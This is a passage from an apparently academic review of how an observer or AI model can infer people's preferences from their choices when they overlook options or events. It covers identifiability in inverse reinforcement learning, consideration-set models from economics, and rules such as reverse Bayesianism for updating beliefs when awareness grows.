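where $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the true rewards, $\beta_{ij}$ is the attention that the comparison receives and $\eta_{ij}$ is a default, such as a habit of picking the longer answer. For any rewards and any amounts of attention, an observer can fit the data perfectly by setting each default to $\ell_{ij} - \beta_{ij}(v_i - v_j)$. More votes only pin down $\ell_{ij}$ more precisely, so they don't help.

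Xing shows that without defaults, the rewards must agree with the majority in every pair, because inattention can shrink a difference but not reverse it. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on evaluators overlooking all the differences equally. The evaluator who sees that a block of code is valid but misses its security vulnerability may prefer it to a safer block, and the model can account for her choice only with a default.

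### A milder ambiguity

Even if the observer knows exactly how a person plans, several reward functions may fit her behaviour. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which action is best. In tasks with many steps, there is a further possibility called potential shaping:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the situation that follows $s$, $\gamma$ is the discount rate (how much a reward counts if it comes one step later), and $\Phi$ can assign any number to each situation. If a walker gains 5 points when she enters a square and loses 5 points when she leaves it, then, ignoring discounting, she has no reason to change her route. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the choice of $\Phi$ is the only ambiguity in a standard model if the observer knows the environment, the discount rate and the planner. Rawat and Rust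 (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the identification problem as one that economics and machine learning share, although the two fields developed their methods separately.

The ambiguity from potential shaping is much less serious than the one Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Reward functions related by potential shaping all rank policies in the same way, so an assistant can use any of them as long as the discount rate stays the same. Under unrestricted unawareness, two reward functions can fit the same choices equally well but rank policies in opposite ways. Watching the shopper in other environments doesn't help, because in each new shop she may again be aware only of what she buys.

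Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, suggest what to do when some ambiguity remains. The observer collects all the reward functions that fit the data into a feasible set $\mathcal{F}$. It then chooses the $x$ that solves

$$\min_x \max_{r \in \mathcal{F}} L(r, x)$$

where $L(r,x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ if $r$ is the true reward function. The solution is the choice with the smallest worst-case loss, and the size of that loss indicates how much the data leave open. This is a sensible approach when $\mathcal{F}$ is small. If any blind spot is possible, $\mathcal{F}$ contains every reward function, and the answer is the same as it was before the observer saw anything.

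Knowing the reward function doesn't remove all ambiguity either, because the observer may still be unsure what the agent believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies AI systems that pursue a known goal optimally and know exactly what their actions do in their usual environment. In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the observer wants to predict its choice for patients whose blood pressure is controlled by a second drug. Two models of the disease fit everything the observer has seen, but the best treatment for these patients differs between them.

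### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

In practice, observers assume a particular planner, usually the Boltzmann rule, and hope that it is close enough to the person's real one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask how close it has to be. They measure the error in the inferred reward function on a scale from 0 (it ranks all policies as the true reward function does) to 1 (it ranks them in the opposite order).

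Some mistakes are harmless. If a person follows the Boltzmann rule and the observer has the wrong value of $\beta$, the inferred reward function still ranks every policy correctly. But if the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount rate or about what the person's actions lead to, the error can be 0.5 or more, which Skalse and Abate consider very large.

The last of these results matters for unawareness of events, because a person who has never thought of an event acts on a different model of the world from the observer's. Take the couple who book a hotel on a town square without thinking of street festivals. Suppose a quiet night there is worth 1 to them, a festival night is worth −99, and the chance of a festival is 1%. On average the hotel is worth $0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-99) = 0$, but they act as if it were worth 1. An observer who knows what a quiet night is worth to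 them, and assumes they know about the 1% chance, must conclude that a festival night is also worth 1 to them. That estimate is too high by 100, although the couple overlooked only a 1% chance. If the chance were one in 1,000, the error could be 1,000. An assistant that relied on this conclusion might book them a room in festival week.

Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny error in how the observer expects a person to behave can lead it to infer almost the opposite of her preferences. This holds for the Boltzmann rule and for any other planner in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward function. For example, when $\beta$ is 2, the shopper buys pack A 50.5% of the time if it is worth 0.01 more to her than pack B, and 49.5% of the time if B is worth 0.01 more. So an observer whose model is off by just over one percentage point can get her favourite wrong.

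These worst-case results show that the error is large for some reward functions, not that it is large for most people. The peanut calculation also suggests that the error may not always matter, since a shopper who is almost indifferent loses almost nothing if she gets the other pack. Hong and colleagues could be more optimistic partly because the squared error in their guarantee can be tiny even when the rankings are opposite. But the shopper's purchases may also be evenly split because she rarely notices a difference that she would care about a great deal. The observer would then be making a serious mistake that her choices alone would not reveal.

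Skalse and Abate's general condition helps show which oversights are dangerous. For the Boltzmann rule, a wrong model does little harm if and only if the person always behaves as the model predicts for somebody with nearly the same preferences. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a similar condition and concludes that the inferred reward function carries over to new environments about as well as the person's own performance allows. However, a thrifty shopper who has never noticed B doesn't meet the condition. She buys A every week, as somebody with a strong taste for flashy packs would, but her own preferences are very different. If she had overlooked only packs she would have rejected anyway, she would have behaved much as if she had noticed them, and the paper's conclusion would apply.

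The observer may get no warning that the inferred reward function is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when people don't follow the assumed model, the method can still converge on a well-defined reward function that isn't theirs.

### Are arbitrary blind spots a straw man?

A natural objection is that people overlook things for reasons, such as a low shelf, a long contract or an unfamiliar idea, and these reasons don't change to fit each choice.

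Suppose the shop discounts either A or B each week, and for ten weeks the shopper buys whichever is cheaper. If she cares about price, sees both packs and follows the Boltzmann rule, she chooses the cheaper pack with the usual 88% probability each week, so the probability of all ten choices is $0.88^{10}$, or about 0.28. If she doesn't care about price and notices only one pack, chosen at random, each week, the probability is 1 in 1,024. Her purchases are therefore nearly 290 times as likely under the first explanation. The second explanation fits only if her attention happened to follow the discounts for ten weeks in a row, and an observer can reasonably give that coincidence a very low prior probability.

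There is also practical evidence that observers can learn something useful without solving the general problem. Rawat and Rust describe a model of drivers' route preferences that Google Maps estimated from 110 million trips. The model improved the quality of Google Maps' suggested routes by 16–24%. This doesn't establish that the model is right about the drivers' preferences, since some drivers may not have known about the shortcuts they didn't take.

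The objection shows that choices can be evidence of what a person wants, but they aren't enough on their own, because the observer also has to know which blind spots are likely. Suppose the shop puts the discounted pack on a stand by the door each week, and the shopper never looks any further. Her attention then follows the discounts for an ordinary reason. The probability that she buys the cheaper pack every week is 1 if she doesn't care about price and sees only the stand, and 0.28 if she cares about price and sees both packs. Her purchases therefore favour the stand explanation by about 3.6 to 1. A higher $\beta$ would narrow the gap but never reverse it, since no explanation can give her purchases a probability above 1.

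The observer must therefore learn about her blind spots from something other than these purchases. Existing studies do the same. The study of inattentive drivers could estimate what they tended to ignore because it took their reward function as known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks for which the rewards are known or can be labelled. In Rane and colleagues' study, the people who correctly guessed what the walker wanted had a hint from their instructions. Armstrong and Mindermann think people can judge each other's motives in everyday life only because they share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about what others want and what mistakes they make.

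Even evidence about attention needs interpretation. The observer could watch the shopper's eyes or ask her which packs she saw, but in Armstrong and Mindermann's framework her glances and answers are part of her behaviour too. The observer has to assume that she is probably aware of what she looks at and that she usually tells the truth. With these modest assumptions, the observer can learn a lot. For instance, the shop could put the more expensive pack on the stand for a week. If she buys it, she probably wasn't choosing on price. If she walks past it to the cheaper one, she has seen more than the stand. But an observer who allowed her attention to change in any way could explain either result, no matter what she wants.

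## What assumptions or data make preferences recoverable?

To learn what a shopper wants, an observer must either assume limits on what she can overlook or find evidence besides her purchases. Economists have mostly assumed limits on how attention can change, while researchers in reward inference have mostly looked for better data.

Some of these proposals suit a person who has no concept of an option, while others suit only a person who skips part of a menu in front of her. Some need data that few observers could get, and some rest on assumptions that nobody could check without already knowing what the person wants.

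### Taking an option away

One weak restriction concerns what happens when an option disappears. Let $M$ be the menu, meaning the options actually on offer, and let $\Gamma(M)$ be the person's consideration set. Masatlioglu and colleagues call $\Gamma$ an attention filter if

$$\Gamma(M \setminus \{y\}) = \Gamma(M) \quad \text{whenever } y \notin \Gamma(M)$$

The assumption is that removing an option a person hadn't noticed doesn't change what she notices. This is true, for example, of somebody who reads only the first page of search results or looks only at the three cheapest suppliers.

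Suppose a shop sells three packs of peanuts, X, Y and Z, and sometimes runs out of one. The shopper always buys the best pack she notices.

| Packs on the shelf | What she buys |
|---|---|
| X, Y and Z | X |
| X and Y | X |
| Y and Z | Y |
| X and Z | Z |

She buys X when the shop has all three packs, but switches to Z when Y runs out. If she hadn't noticed Y among the three, its absence would not have changed her consideration set, and she would still have bought X. So she must have noticed Y, and since she bought X anyway, she prefers X to Y.

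We can't tell where Z belongs in her ranking. She may like Z best but overlook it whenever Y is on the shelf. She may like it least but overlook X when only X and Z are there. Z may also come between the other two. Her purchases therefore rule out only three of the six possible rankings. More generally, Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that an observer who assumes nothing beyond an attention filter can learn only the comparisons that come from such removals and those that follow from them by transitivity (if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z).

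Even so, this can correct a serious mistake. In one of their examples, a shopper visits only the first aisle of a supermarket, which holds two products. She likes W best, then X, then Z, then Y. The shop always puts Y and Z in the first aisle if it has them. It never puts X in the same aisle as Y, because both come in large boxes, and it puts W there only if space is left. As a result, she never buys X while Y is in stock, and she buys Y when the shop has only X and Y. An observer who assumes that she sees every product will conclude that she prefers Y to X. But when Y sells out, she switches from Z to X, which shows that she prefers Z to Y. When Z sells out as well, she switches from X to W, which shows that she prefers X to Z, and therefore X to Y.

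The assumption suits people who lack a concept because, as Masatlioglu and colleagues point out, someone who is unaware of an option, and unaware that she is missing anything, won't notice when it is removed. An observer can also remove an option without mentioning it, which avoids the problem Li raised for tests that use bets. However, the method only compares options that the person noticed. If she has never heard of cashews, removing them won't change what she buys, so the observer will never find out whether she would like them, but won't count them as rejected either.

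The assumption can fail if the shop rearranges the shelf. Suppose the shopper notices only X, and then Y runs out. The shop moves Z into Y's place at eye level, where she sees it and buys it. The observer will wrongly conclude that she had compared X with Y. The observer can make the same mistake if a less crowded shelf makes the remaining packs easier to see.

An observer can check for some of these failures without knowing her preferences. If attention works as the model assumes, the inferred comparisons can't form a cycle, with X better than Y, Y better than Z and Z better than X. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that this is the model's only constraint on choices, so choices that pass this check may still come from somebody whose attention works differently.

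The test needs at least four options and many menus. Freer and Nosratabadi note that ten options can form 1,013 menus of two or more. Their stricter assumption, that everyone considers at least two options, lets an observer learn from consistent choices too. If a shopper buys X from a shelf with X, Y and W, she must prefer X to Y or to W. If she also buys Y when the shelf has only Y and W, she prefers Y to W, so she prefers X to W in either case. In their data, fewer than 1% of the participants who fitted the original model failed the stricter one.

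That low failure rate isn't evidence that people compared two options. The original peanut shopper noticed only pack A, so her purchases would pass the stricter test every week. If she is thrifty, the observer would infer the opposite of her preference.

### Attention that varies at random

People don't notice the same things on every visit. Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A Random Attention Model*, therefore let the consideration set vary at random. Let $\mu(S \mid M)$ be the probability that a person considers exactly the options in $S$ when the menu is $M$. Their one condition, monotonic attention, is that

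$$\mu(S \mid M) \le \mu(S \mid M \setminus \{y\})$$

for every option $y$ that is on the menu but not in $S$. The idea is that consideration sets compete for her attention. Removing $y$ eliminates the sets that contain it, and none of the others should become less likely as a result. Attention filters meet this condition, and so does a person who notices each option independently with a fixed probability.

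Removing a product normally makes the others more popular. If a consumer instead buys X less often once Y is removed, monotonic attention implies that she prefers X to Y. Under this assumption, every consideration set without Y is at least as likely after the removal as before, so the occasions on which she chose X without considering Y can't explain the drop. She must therefore sometimes have considered Y and chosen X.

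Cattaneo and colleagues describe an online shopper who uses two search engines and several devices. She likes Z best, then X, then Y, and always buys the best product she sees.

| Products on offer | Buys X | Buys Y | Buys Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y and Z | 50% | 15% | 35% |
| X and Y | 85% | 15% | – |
| X and Z | 15% | – | 85% |
| Y and Z | – | 30% | 70% |

She does half her searches on a tablet that shows only two results, and the search engine lists Y first, X second and Z third. On the tablet she sees Y and X, and buys X. Without Y, she sees X and Z, and buys Z. This is why the share of X falls from 50% to 15% when Y disappears, and the observer correctly infers that she prefers X to Y. No other share falls in this way, so the observer cannot tell where she ranks Z.

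A more specific theory of attention can fit the data exactly and still be wrong. One popular theory, logit attention, assumes that each possible consideration set has a fixed weight and comes up in proportion to it. This theory fits every number in the table exactly, but the only ranking it allows is X, then Y, then Z, which puts her favourite product last.

The monotonic attention assumption avoids this mistake, but often no preferences can be inferred from it. For example, if a person sees every option and follows the Boltzmann rule, removing one option makes her more likely to choose each of the others. Her choices therefore reveal none of her preferences under this assumption, even though she has overlooked nothing.

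As with attention filters, the observer can test whether the inferred comparisons form a cycle. The data must come from one person choosing many times from different menus, or from a group who all have the same preferences. Shops and online platforms have such records for individual customers. But the person's awareness must not grow while the observer collects the records, and they contain no information about products she has never conceived of.

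### Estimating preferences and attention together

Economists who want numerical estimates of preferences, not just rankings, usually add assumptions about prices. *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle, 2019) estimates how strongly households dislike risk, using data on 7,736 American households that bought car and home insurance from one company. For each type of cover, a household chose a deductible, the part of a loss that it pays itself. Lower deductibles came with higher premiums. The data include the menu of deductibles and prices that each household faced.

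A simplified case with two policies shows how they separate attention from preference. Suppose every household considers the policy with full cover, but only some consider the basic one. If prices are high enough, any household that considers both will choose the basic policy. If 90% buy it at those prices, then 90% must have considered it. Suppose 45% buy it at lower prices. Since only 90% consider it, half of those households must prefer it at the lower prices. For each price, the researchers can calculate how risk-averse a household would have to be to find the two policies equally good. Anyone more risk-averse prefers the policy with full cover. By repeating this at many prices, they can work out how risk aversion varies among households.

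The method requires prices that vary widely and don't depend on a household's preferences. It also requires that attention doesn't depend on price or, in the basic version, on preference. If the options households consider can depend on their risk aversion in any way, the observer has one number for each price and two unknowns. Barseghyan and colleagues show that preferences can still be recovered under some limited kinds of dependence. When they allowed for one, they estimated that households with no aversion to risk considered the safer options 15% less often than extremely risk-averse households did.

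From the data on collision insurance, the researchers estimated that every household considered the $1,000 deductible and that 92% considered the $500 one. The $250 deductible was most often the best choice, but few households considered it. When the researchers assumed that households considered practically every option, the average estimate of risk aversion fell by 32%. At the higher estimate, a household would pay $431 to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000, while at the lower one it would pay $300. An observer who ignored limited attention would therefore substantially underestimate how much these households wanted to be insured. Across all three types of insurance, limited attention cost households an average of $50 each.

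One pattern in households' choices of deductible supports the claim that some overlooked options. Lowering the deductible from $250 to $200 costs as much as lowering it from $200 to $100, which adds twice as much cover. Either $250 or $100 is therefore better than $200 for nearly every household. Yet households chose $200 about as often as the other two combined. Recognizing these choices as anomalous requires assuming that households weigh risks in a standard way, but not knowing how much each one dislikes risk.

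These households knew what a deductible was and had the menu available, so the method suits people who skip options, but it isn't designed for people who have never thought of some of the things that could go wrong. The model assumes that each household acts on the claim probability that researchers estimated from insurance records. Suppose a household with the higher risk aversion has thought of only half of the possible causes of a loss, and so acts as if the chance of a loss were 5% when it is 10%. By the model's formula, it would pay about $294 for cover. An observer who assumed it was acting on the full 10% would mistake it for a household with the lower risk aversion. Overlooking half of the causes would therefore distort the estimate of risk aversion about as much as ignoring overlooked options did.

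Barseghyan and Molinari (2023), in *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare*, relax some of these assumptions by looking at two types of car insurance together. They allow attention to one type to depend on attention to the other, which gives 30 possible combinations of deductibles, and they let households follow either of two theories of choice under risk. In return, they assume that a household has the same attitude to risk for both types of insurance, and that prices don't affect which combinations it considers. The second assumption is questionable because a household with a high premium may search harder for something cheaper.

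An experiment can vary menus and attention directly. Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018), in *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, collected 12,297 choices from 2,135 people online. They used every possible menu of their options, always adding a poor default that took no effort to understand. To understand the other options, participants had to solve a small puzzle at one of three levels of difficulty. The options stayed the same across difficulty levels, so people's preferences should have too.

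If everyone had considered every option, the difficulty of the puzzles would not have affected their choices, but it did. The results were consistent with logit attention and preferences that differ between people but not between levels of difficulty. Under this model, 24% of people may have missed their best option when the puzzles were hardest, 17% at the middle level and 4% when they were easiest. The effect of difficulty is good evidence of limited attention, and it doesn't depend on knowing what anyone wanted. The percentages are less certain because they depend on logit attention, which can fit choices perfectly and still imply the wrong preferences. The participants could also have understood any option by solving its puzzle, so none of them lacked a concept.

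Barseghyan and colleagues describe a study of personal computers by Michelle Goeree, who assumed that adverts affect which computers people consider but not how much they like them. If this is right, differences in exposure to adverts separate unawareness from dislike; advertising records are fairly easy to get. But adverts also persuade, and a later study of vending machines allowed for both effects. Checking Goeree's assumption requires knowing whether an advert changed people's tastes or only made them aware of the product. Surveys of which brands people know can help, although naming a brand in a survey makes people aware of it.

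### Learning from people whose goals are known

Another approach is to collect examples of behaviour from people whose goals the observer already knows. *Supervised Reward Inference* trains a neural network on such examples to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without a model of how people plan. One part of the network, $f$, turns a set of recorded behaviours $\tau$ into a summary of the task. Another part, $g$, uses the summary to predict the reward $r(s)$ of any state $s$. Training minimises the average squared error:

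$$\min_{f,\,g}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(g(s, f(\tau)) - r(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

With enough data, the prediction approaches the average reward across all the tasks that produce that behaviour. Suppose the training data come from shoppers with known tastes. Half like flashy packs, half are thrifty, and each has an even chance of noticing the plain pack. If a new shopper buys pack A, a network trained on these purchases would give a 63% chance that she likes flashy packs. Averaging over what she might have noticed would give the same figure, but someone would have to specify how attention works.

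The network is reliable only if people behave the same way in training and in use. If only 10% of shoppers in a new shop notice the plain pack, the network will still output 63%, although the right answer is 52%.

The method performed well in simulations of a robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it somewhere. The demonstrators were computer programs that only gestured towards the goal and never picked anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, where 1 means reaching the goal, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true rewards and zero or less for methods that imitate the demonstrator. Inferring the rewards took 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states that the simulator labelled with their rewards. When the demonstrator circled around the wrong place, the score fell from 0.78 to 0.02 if the data was cut to 80 tasks, each with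 100 labelled states.

With real people, rewards are harder to obtain. Researchers could assign people a goal and pay them to reach it, as is common in experiments, and hide a route or an event so that the network learns how people behave when they have overlooked one. But to explain the goal, researchers would have to mention everything that counts towards it, so nobody in the training data would lack the concept of something that matters. Testing the network on tasks kept out of training would show how accurate its predictions are for people with assigned goals, but not whether people have the same blind spots when they pursue their own.

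### Choosing where to watch

An observer can also learn more by choosing the situations in which a person acts. Some differences in reward don't affect behaviour in a given environment. For instance, nobody can tell how much a walker would like a square she can't reach. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes an observer that first tries each available environment in turn, then picks the one it expects to learn most from. In a test with 100 random mazes, a version that picked this way from the start needed 20 demonstrations to reach an accuracy that took 100 when it went through the mazes in order. It often picked mazes in which the walker couldn't reach any goal. If she wanders evenly around such a maze, she probably has no favourite among the other squares.

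This inference depends on her knowing the maze. The method assumes that she plans well in every environment, apart from a known amount of randomness, and that her reward is a weighted sum of features that the observer can list. If she hasn't noticed the only passage to the goal, she may wander as though the goal were out of reach. The observer, who knows about the passage, will conclude that she doesn't care about the goal. The paper extends its guarantees to people who plan imperfectly, but the possible error grows as their plans get worse, so it is large for someone who misses the only way to the goal.

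The observer could instead infer what the person has noticed along with what she wants, and choose environments in which the suspected blind spot makes no difference. In the study of walkers by Rane and colleagues, the maze that revealed the walker's preference was the one in which she didn't need the passages. Such a maze is a good source of evidence if the observer can set one up, but that requires having thought of the passages. The maze also allows a partial check, because a preference that appears only when the passages don't matter suggests that she hadn't noticed them.

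This works less well when the person lacks a concept. Suppose the couple who have never thought of street festivals are choosing hotels in towns that don't have any. An observer can learn how they weigh price against comfort, but not how much they would mind the noise of a festival. The paper proves a similar limit for its own method. If some part of the reward doesn't affect choices in any available environment, more demonstrations won't reveal it, and the observer needs a different environment. For the couple, it would have to be one in which they know that festivals happen.

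## How should beliefs change when someone becomes aware of something new, and do they?

Suppose the couple who booked a hotel on a town square hear about street festivals for the first time, and then book their next hotel on a side street. An observer trying to learn their preferences from both bookings has to know how their beliefs changed in between, because the observer will attribute to their preferences any difference that the change in beliefs doesn't explain. A rule for deriving their new beliefs from their old ones would make this much easier.

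Bayesians have such a rule for ordinary learning, called conditioning. If someone learns that an event $E$ has happened, her new probability for any event $A$ is

$$P_E(A) = \frac{P(A \cap E)}{P(E)}$$

A Bayesian who learns that $E$ is true drops the states in which $E$ is false and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one. If the couple learn that it will rain, for example, they drop the dry nights from their list. But at first their list contains no festivals, so they have no event "festival" to condition on. Conditioning also can't add the missing states, because it only removes states.

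Steele and Stefánsson point out in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that conditioning on $E$ amounts to two requirements. The person becomes certain of $E$, and the probabilities she gave to everything else on the supposition that $E$ is true stay the same. Most proposals for growing awareness try to preserve something like the second requirement, so that a new idea disturbs old beliefs as little as possible.

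### Keeping the old ratios

The best-known proposal is reverse Bayesianism, from Karni and Vierø. Let $P$ be a person's probabilities before her awareness grows and $P^+$ her probabilities afterwards. For any two possibilities $A$ and $B$ that she was already aware of and didn't think impossible, the rule requires

$$\frac{P^+(A)}{P^+(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Suppose the couple think a dry night is twice as likely as a wet one. When they become aware of festivals, each possibility splits in two, which is a refinement. The table shows one update the rule allows, with numbers from *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper, 2025).

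| | Before | After: no festival | After: festival | After: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry night | 2/3 | 3/6 | 1/6 | 4/6 |
| Wet night | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/6 |

A dry night is still twice as likely as a wet one. In a refinement, the old possibilities still cover everything that could happen, so their probabilities must still add up to one. Keeping the same ratios therefore leaves each probability unchanged.

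In an expansion, the old probabilities have to shrink to make room for the new possibility. *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) describes an example by the philosopher Richard Bradley, who defends the rule. Somebody gives cold, rainy weather a probability of 0.4 and cold, snowy weather 0.1, and spreads the other 0.5 over other kinds of weather. Then it occurs to her that it might be misty, which we can suppose excludes all the others. If she gives mist a probability of 0.2, the probabilities of rain and snow drop to 0.32 and 0.08. If she gives mist 0.6, they drop to 0.16 and 0.04, and in both cases rain is still four times as likely as snow.

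The rule is Bayesian updating in reverse. If she assigns mist a probability of 0.2 and then learns that there will be no mist, conditioning raises her probability of rain from 0.32 to 0.32/0.8 = 0.4 and returns her to the beliefs she held before she thought of mist.

Karni and Vierø obtain both kinds of growth from one model, in which a state specifies the consequence of every available act. Two acts and two possible consequences give $2^2 = 4$ states. If the person discovers a third consequence, there are $3^2 = 9$ states, including the original four, so this is an expansion. If she discovers a third act instead, there are $2^3 = 8$ states, because each original state splits into two.

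They derive the rule from assumptions about choice. Suppose the person in the weather example cares only about her average winnings. She is then indifferent between a bet that pays $10 if it is cold and rainy and one that pays $40 if it is cold and snowy. After she thinks of mist, neither bet pays anything in misty weather. Karni and Vierø assume that if two acts have the same results in every new state, discovering those states doesn't change how she ranks them. She must therefore still be indifferent, so rain must still be four times as likely as snow. (They also assume that her attitude to known risks stays the same, which is an assumption about tastes that needs its own examination.)

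The same formula applies when someone discovers that a possibility she had ruled out can happen. So if a person follows the rule, an observer can't tell from her bets on rain and snow whether she had dismissed mist or had never thought of it.

### How likely is the new possibility?

Reverse Bayesianism doesn't specify how probable the new possibility should be. The couple in the table give a festival a probability of one in three, but one in a thousand or near certainty would fit the rule equally well.

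Karni and Vierø acknowledge that this may look like a serious limitation, but reply that ordinary Bayesianism has the same one, since it specifies how people should revise a prior and not which prior they should start with. In both theories, an observer can infer the missing probabilities from how the person bets.

This is a fair defence of the rule as a standard of rationality, but it is less help to an observer trying to infer preferences. Suppose the couple will now pay $20 more for a night on the side street. They may think a festival has a probability of 10% and mind it as much as losing $200, or they may put it at 1% and mind it as much as losing $2,000. Their old beliefs about the weather don't help to separate the two, so the observer would need to see them bet on festivals or find out what they had heard about the town. The basic rule doesn't determine the new probability, though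 Schipper notes that the economists Surajeet Chakravarty, David Kelsey and Joshua Teitelbaum pin it down with an additional assumption.

### When a new idea favours one old belief over another

The rule can fail even where it does make a prediction. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of a man who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which hadn't occurred to him. He now thinks an affair is less likely, relative to an ordinary friendship, than he did before the suggestion.

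Some made-up numbers show what has happened. Suppose that before he saw anything he gave an affair a probability of 5% and friendship 95%. He thought a secret visit had a 50% chance if they were having an affair, but only a 1% chance if they were just friends, since he couldn't think of an innocent reason for one. After the sighting, the probability of an affair is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.5}{0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.01} = 0.72$$

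Once he thinks of the party, he raises the chance of a secret visit between friends to 10%, and the same calculation gives 0.21. He has seen nothing new, but the party gives him a better explanation of what he had already seen, and that explanation favours friendship.

In another of their examples, a refinement has the same effect. Someone thinks the local cinema is equally likely to be showing a thriller or a comedy. She then realises that films in a foreign language differ in how hard they are to follow. She considers the cinema's owner simple-minded, so she expects easy language, which she associates with thrillers. If she thinks easy language is 80% likely, and that three in four easy films are thrillers but only one in four hard ones, the probability of a thriller rises from 50% to $0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 65\%$.

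Their third example is less convincing. They point out that nineteenth-century physicists had never thought of special relativity, and that the theory later changed their successors' confidence in various claims about the speed of light. But those successors also had arguments and experiments for accepting the theory, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from awareness alone.

One possible defence of the rule is that the filmgoer is correcting a mistake, since she already knew what the owner was like and should have expected a thriller from the start. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she couldn't have drawn this conclusion before, because she lacked the idea that connects the owner's character to the type of film. This seems right, and the same is probably true of many other discoveries.

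Another reply is that "they are having an affair" means something different once the man has thought of the party, so the rule doesn't compare the two probabilities. Steele and Stefánsson find this ad hoc. It would also make the rule useless in practice, since an observer could excuse any change this way.

Defenders can also split the episode into two steps, in which the man first becomes aware of the party and keeps his old ratios, then learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing happens at the second step for him to learn from. An observer also sees only the beginning and end of the episode. If any departure from the rule is attributed to a second step, no counterexample can refute the rule, but it no longer predicts what people will believe.

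They also consider a more modest rule, which they call awareness rigidity:

$$P^+(A \mid T^*) = P(A)$$

Here $T^*$ stands for everything the person used to think possible, described in her new vocabulary. The man passes this test if the extra nine percentage points in the chance of a visit all come from the party, so that he still puts the chance at 72% if he supposes nobody is planning one. But in a refinement, $T^*$ covers every new state, so the modest rule requires all the old probabilities to stay the same, and the filmgoer breaks it. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether a rational person could break it in an expansion too.

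They conclude that reverse Bayesianism holds only where the new possibility is evidentially irrelevant to the two old ones, meaning that it doesn't favour either over the other. To use this version, an observer has to know what the person takes to be evidence for what. The observer can't learn this from the person's old probabilities if they didn't include one for the new possibility.

### The other tenant and the other tails

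Mahtani argues that restricting the rule in this way still isn't enough, and uses a pair of cases to show it.

In the first case, a guest is staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. The guest hears someone singing in the shower and assigns a probability of 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob. Since Bob is the only tenant the guest has thought of, the guest also assigns 0.5 to "a tenant is singing". The guest then realises that there may be another tenant.

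The unrestricted rule fails because it gives the other tenant probability zero. "Bob" and "a tenant" had equal probabilities, so they must stay equal, even though the tenant who is singing could now be either Bob or the other one. Limiting the rule to possibilities that exclude each other gives the same result. The landlord and "a tenant" must stay equal, and one of them is singing, so each keeps 0.5. The landlord and Bob must also stay equal, so Bob keeps 0.5 too, which leaves zero for the other tenant.

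The restricted version does better. Under the definition Mahtani takes from Steele and Stefánsson, two old possibilities keep the same probability ratio if the new one excludes them both, or if supposing the new one is true would leave their ratio unchanged. If the other tenant is singing, neither the landlord nor Bob is, so these two must stay equally likely. The possibility that a tenant is singing can become more likely. The guest could sensibly end up with 0.4 for the landlord, 0.4 for Bob and 0.2 for the other tenant.

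In the second case, someone is about to watch a fair ten-pence coin being tossed. She believes that the tails side always shows a lion, so she assigns a probability of 0.5 each to heads and a lion. Then she learns that some of these coins show Stonehenge on tails. Heads and the lion both exclude Stonehenge, just as the landlord and Bob both excluded the other tenant, so the restricted rule treats the coin the same way as the singer.

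| Possibilities | Before | After, by the restricted rule | After, by common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord, Bob, other tenant | 0.5, 0.5, – | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
| Heads, lion, Stonehenge | 0.5, 0.5, – | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |

In the second row, the rule assigns a 60% probability to a fair coin landing tails. Intuitively, the probability assigned to Stonehenge should come only from the lion's. Because the two cases have the same form, Mahtani doubts that any formal restriction could give the right answer in both.

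Steele and Stefánsson's account covers only growth that is purely a refinement or purely an expansion, and these cases are a mixture. "A tenant" has been refined into two possibilities, while "landlord or Bob" has been expanded to include a third. Mahtani replies that such mixtures are extremely common, because people often know of one way something could happen and later discover others. Many cases that matter to an assistant are like this. For example, a traveller who knows of one train to the airport, and then hears that there is also a bus, is in the same position as the guest.

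The two cases differ in the reasons behind the numbers. The guest gave 0.5 to a tenant because there seemed to be two people who could be singing, and now there seem to be three. The coin gets 0.5 for tails because it is fair and has two sides, however many designs the mint uses. An observer who knows only that somebody's probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 can't tell which reason applies. The same problem arises in Li's example, where Alex switches his bet when he hears about the red balls. An observer who assumed that he still thought black twice as likely as white would have to explain the switch by a change in what he wants.

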